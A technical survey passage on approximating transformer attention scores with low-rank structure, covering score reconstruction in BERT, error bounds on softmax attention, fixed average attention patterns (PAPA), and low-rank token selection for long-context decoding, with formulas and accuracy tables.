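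Setting the derivative with respect to $R$ to zero gives $R\,C_{P,P} = C_{\text{rest},P}$, so the best choice is

$$R = C_{\text{rest},P}\,C_{P,P}^{-1}$$

This is ordinary least-squares regression without a constant term. Putting it back into the error leaves

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_{\text{rest},\text{rest}} - C_{\text{rest},P}\,C_{P,P}^{-1}\,C_{P,\text{rest}}\big)$$

The error depends only on the covariance and on the choice of $P$, so it can be calculated without running the model again.

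Take two scores with the covariance

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a total energy of 6. If we compute the first score, the best estimate of the second is 2/4 = 0.5 times the first, and the remaining error is 2 − 2²/4 = 1. If we compute the second instead, the best estimate of the first is equal to it, and the remaining error is 4 − 2²/2 = 2. Computing the first score is better because it leaves an error of 1 out of 6 rather than 2 out of 6.

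Trying every possible set is out of the question. There are about $10^{20}$ ways to choose 16 scores from a row of 128. Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore add one score at a time, each time taking the one that reduces the error most. If $C'$ is the covariance of the errors that remain so far, computing score $i$ reduces their total by

$$\frac{\sum_j (C'_{ij})^2}{C'_{ii}}$$

where the sum includes $i$ itself. In the example, this gives (16 + 4)/4 = 5 for the first score and (4 + 4)/2 = 4 for the second, so the greedy rule picks the first. It would then update the covariance and choose again.

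Eigenvectors summarize the scores with less error than the same number of exact scores. In the example, the leading eigenvalue is about 5.24, so projecting onto its eigenvector leaves an error of only 0.76. Eigenvectors also gave a lower error than exact scores in BERT-base. The positions that the greedy rule selected often lay along shifted diagonals, as the leading eigenvectors do. This pattern was clearer when each row had to be predicted from its own scores.

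### The cost of reconstruction

An exact score takes $d$ multiplications, one for each component of the query and key. Predicting a score from $k$ others takes $k$. For one row of $n$ scores, the exact part therefore costs $kd$ and the prediction about $kn$, compared with $nd$ for computing the whole row. The ratio is

$$\frac{k(d+n)}{nd} = \frac{k}{n} + \frac{k}{d}$$

With $n = 128$ and $d = 64$, the ratio is 0.375 for $k = 16$, 0.5625 for $k = 24$ and 0.75 for $k = 32$. Above 42 exact scores per row, prediction takes more multiplications than it saves. Longer inputs don't change this much, because the term $k/d$ doesn't depend on length, so $k$ must always be below 64. The ratio leaves out the weighted sum of the values, which takes as many multiplications as the exact scores. Including it raises the ratio for $k = 24$ to 0.78.

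Reconstructing the whole matrix at once uses the relations between rows, and so gives a lower error for the same number of exact scores. But each predicted score now depends on all the computed ones in the matrix. If there are $\bar k$ of these, the cost ratio is

$$\frac{\bar k\,(d+n^2)}{n^2 d}$$

which reaches 1 at $\bar k \approx 64$, out of 16,384 scores. Predicting the matrix from 200 exact scores would take about three times as much work as computing every score directly. For the price of 16 exact scores in every row, or 2,048 in all, the whole-matrix method can afford only 24. Bhojanapalli and colleagues accordingly found that row-by-row reconstruction gave the better trade-off between error and cost, and used it in their tests of accuracy.

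### Accuracy with approximate scores

The first test applied the approximation to a BERT-base model that had already been trained with exact attention. With exact scores, the model predicted 66.0% of masked words correctly.

| Approximation in each row | $k = 16$ | $k = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto $k$ eigenvectors | 50.8% | 61.0% |
| $k$ exact scores, the rest predicted | 51.6% | 59.7% |

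Accuracy fell by five percentage points even when every row kept 64 of its 128 directions. The 64 discarded directions were the weakest, so together they can hold at most about half of the energy outside the first eigenvalue. That eigenvalue dominates most rows, so the lost energy must have been small, but the model evidently uses some of it.

The two methods also show that a smaller squared error doesn't guarantee better predictions. Projecting onto the leading $k$ eigenvectors gives the lowest average squared error of any $k$ directions, yet at $k = 16$ the model did slightly better with 16 exact scores and estimates of the rest. This may be because reconstruction leaves some scores exact, whereas projection can change every score in a row.

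These figures come from separate eigenvectors for each row. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report no accuracy for a model restricted to the 200 leading global directions, the ones used for the 90% figure, so whether those directions are enough remains untested.

They then trained new models with reconstruction built in, using exact attention only in the last layer. They used the greedy rule to fix which positions to compute, and initialized $R$ at its least-squares value. In one version $R$ stayed fixed, in another all layers shared one trained $R$, and in a third each layer had its own trained $R$. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the MNLI figures are averages of three runs.

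| | Exact | $k = 16$ | $k = 24$ | $k = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.75 |
| Masked words, fixed $R$ | 66.0 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| Masked words, common $R$ | 66.0 | 64.5 | 65.5 | 64.7 |
| Masked words, separate $R$ | 66.0 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| MNLI, fixed $R$ | 81.6 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 77.2 |
| MNLI, common $R$ | 81.6 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| MNLI, separate $R$ | 81.6 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 79.7 |

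The model loses far less accuracy when it is trained with the approximation than when the approximation is applied after training. At $k = 16$, it predicts about 64% of masked words correctly instead of about 52%. Differences of one point between settings may be noise, since accuracy on masked words with a fixed $R$ was lower at $k = 24$ than at $k = 16$.

Training $R$ helped in nearly every case, which Bhojanapalli and colleagues take to mean that the least-squares value is not the best one for accuracy. On MNLI, a single $R$ shared across layers did as well as separate ones, or better. Sharing should have hurt accuracy if the layers needed very different relations between their scores. The result therefore fits the overlap between layers in the ordinary model, although here the layers could adapt to the matrix they had to share.

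A network can thus learn to work with attention scores that follow a fixed linear rule, but an ordinary BERT has not learned this, and its performance drops much more when the rule is imposed. The method also needs a fixed input length, because $P$ and $R$ refer to particular positions. To address this, the team suggested modelling shorter stretches of text and applying the same model to each.

### How small errors can move attention

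Energy measures the total squared error, but not which scores the errors fall on. Suppose that in a row of 128 scores, one token has a score of 7 and the other 127 alternate between 2 and −2. The token with the high score accounts for 9% of the energy and receives 69% of the attention. An approximation that sets its score to zero and reproduces the others exactly keeps 91% of the energy, but the token's share of attention drops to 0.2%.

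Lee proved a general limit on such changes. If $a$ and $b$ are the exact and approximate scores in a row, then

$$\sum_j \big|\mathrm{softmax}(a)_j - \mathrm{softmax}(b)_j\big| \;\le\; \max_j |a_j - b_j|$$

The left side can never exceed 2, so the limit is useless when one score is off by 7. If the same squared error were spread evenly over the row, every score would be off by 0.62, and at most 31% of the attention could move. The limit depends on the largest single error, which the leading eigenvectors do not restrict. They mainly capture patterns that recur at the same positions in many texts. A link between a pronoun and a name falls on a different entry each time, so they are likely to miss the peak it produces.

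For a score matrix reduced to its $r$ strongest singular components, Lee derives a second limit,

$$\sum_j \big|\alpha_{ij} - \alpha^{(r)}_{ij}\big| \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\sum_{m>r}\sigma_m$$

where $\alpha^{(r)}_{ij}$ are the attention weights after the reduction, $\sigma_m$ are the singular values, and no squared entry of any singular vector exceeds $\beta/\sqrt n$. In five decoder models the median $\beta$ was between 2.5 and 5.6. The formula adds up singular values rather than their squares, so a long tail of small ones makes it very loose. Suppose a 256-token input has scores of typical size 1, and 20 components leave out 2% of the energy, spread evenly over 44 others. With $\beta = 4$, the limit is about 60, thirty times the largest change that is possible. Nor does it become tighter for longer inputs, as the factor $1/\sqrt n$ might suggest. If the scores keep their typical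 size, the singular values grow in proportion to $n$.

Lee's measurements are therefore more informative than the limit. The table converts them into the share of attention that moves to other tokens, with ranges covering the five models.

| Components kept | Variance kept in the median head | Attention moved, average row | Attention moved, worst row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90–98% | 16–23% | 45–66% |
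| 20 | 96–99% | 9–15% | 26–42% |
| 40 | 99–100% | 3–7% | 8–20% |

Even when the leading directions retain at least 96% of the variance, a typical head has at least one query that puts 25% to 40% of its attention on the wrong tokens.

Two score matrices with the same singular values, and therefore the same energy, can produce very different attention. In Li and Yao's example, described earlier, both matrices are for 128 tokens. One has the value 9.7 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the first token gives 99.2% of its attention to itself. The other has 0.076 in every entry, so every token gives 0.8% of its attention to each token, including itself.

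The stable rank of attention weights can depend heavily on where the scores fall in the matrix, even when the scores' singular values stay the same. Li and Yao took the singular values of GPT-2's score matrices, placed them on the diagonal of new matrices with zeros everywhere else, and applied softmax. At 1,024 tokens, the resulting weights had a median stable rank of 27.5, compared with 1.18 for GPT-2's actual attention weights.

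Misplaced attention may do little damage to the output, because a head returns a weighted sum of values, and moving attention between two tokens with similar values barely changes that sum. But errors in one layer alter the vectors from which later layers compute their queries and keys. Lee does not establish how far these errors cancel or accumulate over many layers, or how they affect a model's predictions. The drop from 66.0% to 61.0% with half of each row's directions is a partial answer for BERT.

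### Replacing attention with its average

A more drastic approximation, called PAPA, gives each head the same attention weights for every input. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) computes these weights by averaging the head's attention weights over many texts. The values that the head mixes still depend on the input's words.

They applied it to the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later encoder. To see what the pretrained models themselves could do, they froze the weights and trained only a small classifier on the vectors from all layers. The six English tasks were CoLA (grammar), SST-2 (sentiment), MNLI, MRPC (paraphrase detection), NER (labelling names) and POS (labelling parts of speech).

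Fixing every head's attention lowered the scores by an average of 8% relative to the ordinary models. Fixing half of the heads had little effect and sometimes improved the results. But Hassid and colleagues chose that half by first letting each head learn a mixture of its ordinary and average attention for the task, then fixing the heads that put the least weight on ordinary attention.

For RoBERTa-base, they also compared the averages with simpler substitutes, including no attention at all and a single Toeplitz matrix, shared by every head, whose weights decline with distance from the current token. The last column is calculated from the others.

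| Attention | CoLA | MRPC | SST-2 | MNLI | NER | POS | Mean relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 | – |
| Each head's average | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 9% |
| One Toeplitz matrix | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 23% |
| None | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 26% |

The bottom row gives context for the 8%, because it shows that several of these tasks need little attention of any kind. On paraphrase detection, a model without attention scores 0.80 and the ordinary model 0.85, so no substitute for attention could lower the score much. CoLA depends more on attention, and using the average patterns there lowers the score by a third. Across the six tasks, the average patterns recover roughly two thirds of what attention contributes.

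The same table shows that a general preference for nearby words is not enough. Hassid and colleagues found a diagonal pattern, in which each token attends mostly to itself or its neighbours, in about 90% of RoBERTa-base's average matrices. About 40% of the heads put most of their weight on [CLS] or [SEP], sometimes in addition to a diagonal. But using one diagonal matrix for all heads worked hardly better than using no attention, except for labelling names and parts of speech. Much of the benefit must therefore come from the differences between the heads' patterns.

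When the team took the average patterns from MNLI rather than from the task's own texts, no score on the other five tasks changed by more than 0.01. This supports the finding that BERT's leading directions are similar across English datasets, at least for the part of attention that doesn't vary with the text. Fixed [SEP] positions helped the averages. The team always put [SEP] at the end of the input and, for pairs of texts, also in the middle. In ordinary inputs, the [SEP] between two texts changes position, so an average would blur the attention it receives.

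Predicting masked words was harder. With all attention fixed, the logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 in the base models trained on this task, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.7 to 4.5 if the logarithms are natural. It rose by only 0.44 in ELECTRA, which had learned to detect replaced words instead. Hassid and colleagues infer that the other models did worse because they had become too specialised in the task to adjust, not because the task depends more on attention. But ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting masked words, so its performance also had less room to fall.

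A similar doubt applies to their comparison of models. The better a model performed with ordinary attention, the more its performance dropped without it, and they suggest that good models perform well partly because they use attention better. With only six models, the trend could also arise if all of them drop to roughly the same level without ordinary attention, since the best would then drop the most.

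### What fixed patterns imply for BERT's directions

PAPA is directly relevant to the mean patterns in the score covariance. Fixed attention weights are equivalent to fixed scores, since a head that always used the logarithms of those weights as its scores would attend in the same way. A base-sized model with 144 such heads has no within-head covariance, and its scores occupy at most 144 directions. Such a model keeps most of its performance on the six tasks but does much worse at predicting masked words, the task BERT was trained for. The classifiers can therefore achieve much of their performance with very few directions, but predicting masked words well requires scores that vary with the text.

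PAPA's results don't show how much of BERT's energy the mean patterns hold, because the size of the variation from text to text may not reflect how much it matters for these tasks. PAPA also averages the weights after softmax, whereas the mean patterns in the covariance are averages of scores before softmax. This difference may be small in practice. When Li and colleagues fixed a quarter of a decoder's heads halfway through training, as described earlier, average weights and the softmax of average scores worked equally well.

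Much of this tolerance comes from the training that follows. Random preferences for certain positions and distances raised perplexity by about 0.8%, only slightly more than the averages did. When Li and colleagues fixed the same share of heads after training, perplexity rose by 8.2%. BERT also tolerated reconstruction better during training than afterwards. Qwen3-4B, a larger model, tolerated a smaller change without further training. With 10% of its heads fixed, its scores on five tasks fell by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

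Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, used a different average. For each head, they averaged the attention from one vocabulary entry to another across a corpus, so the result depends on which words are present but not on the rest of the context. Early in training, they could substitute this average in every head of Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters without changing the loss on real text. The substitute began to fall short around the time the models learned induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence the way it went before. An average that describes attention well early in training can therefore miss what the trained model does with a particular passage.

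### Low-rank scores as a way to choose tokens

More recent methods, like Loki (discussed earlier), mostly use low-rank scores only to choose tokens and don't feed them to the softmax. An approximation error then does no harm as long as the important tokens are still chosen.

Loki uses the leading directions of each head's keys, but these may not be the ones that determine the attention scores. Suppose a head's keys have two components, the first with a hundred times the variance of the second, and its queries are always zero in the first. Keeping only the first component preserves 99% of the keys' variance but makes every score zero.

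Song, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Joint Subspace Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Decoding*, choose directions for queries and keys together. Let $G_Q$ and $G_K$ be the average outer products of a head's queries and keys, each scaled to have a trace of 1. The error in the scores after projection with a matrix $\Pi$ is then proportional to

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big((I-\Pi)\,G_Q\,(I-\Pi)\,G_K\big)$$

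if queries and keys are independent. No general formula minimises this, so they use the leading eigenvectors of $G_Q + G_K$, which minimise an upper limit on it. In the example above, this rule keeps the weaker component of the keys, the only one that affects the scores.

With the joint directions, using 32 of 128 dimensions and 256 selected tokens, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 49.2 on a set of long-input tasks, compared with 48.4 with full attention and 45.7 with Loki. The joint directions outperformed Loki by much more at predicting the text of books at a length of 128,000 tokens, where perplexity was 10.4 with full attention, 11.5 with the joint directions and 56.3 with Loki. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has about 700 billion parameters, solved 87.5% of a set of competition mathematics problems with the method and 86.7% with full attention.

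These directions are fixed in advance from sample texts, so they also test how far such structure carries over. Song and colleagues found that the choice of corpus made almost no difference, but the length of the sample texts did. At 128,000 tokens, perplexity was 11.3 to 11.5 with directions computed from texts of that length, and 16.1 to 18.3 with directions computed from 32,000-token texts. These directions are not positional patterns like BERT's, but the result is still a reason not to assume that structure measured at 128 tokens holds for much longer inputs.

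*Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead computes new low-rank factors for every prompt. On a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments through 4,000 tokens, a Llama 3 model scored 99.0% with full attention. With 256 selected tokens, it scored 98.8% at rank 16 but only 56.8% at rank 8. Selecting 1,024 tokens at rank 8 raised the score to 100%, so selecting more tokens can make up for ranking them less accurately. But at 128,000 tokens and rank 32, the method found the right item among many similar ones in only 42% of cases, compared with 99% for a competing method.

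*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) uses low-rank structure to make training more efficient by compressing attention data. It reports that queries, keys and values have low stable rank in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with queries and keys generally slightly lower than values. A matrix with low stable rank can still have many small components, but a model trained with this compression can adjust to losing them, as the BERT models trained with reconstruction did.
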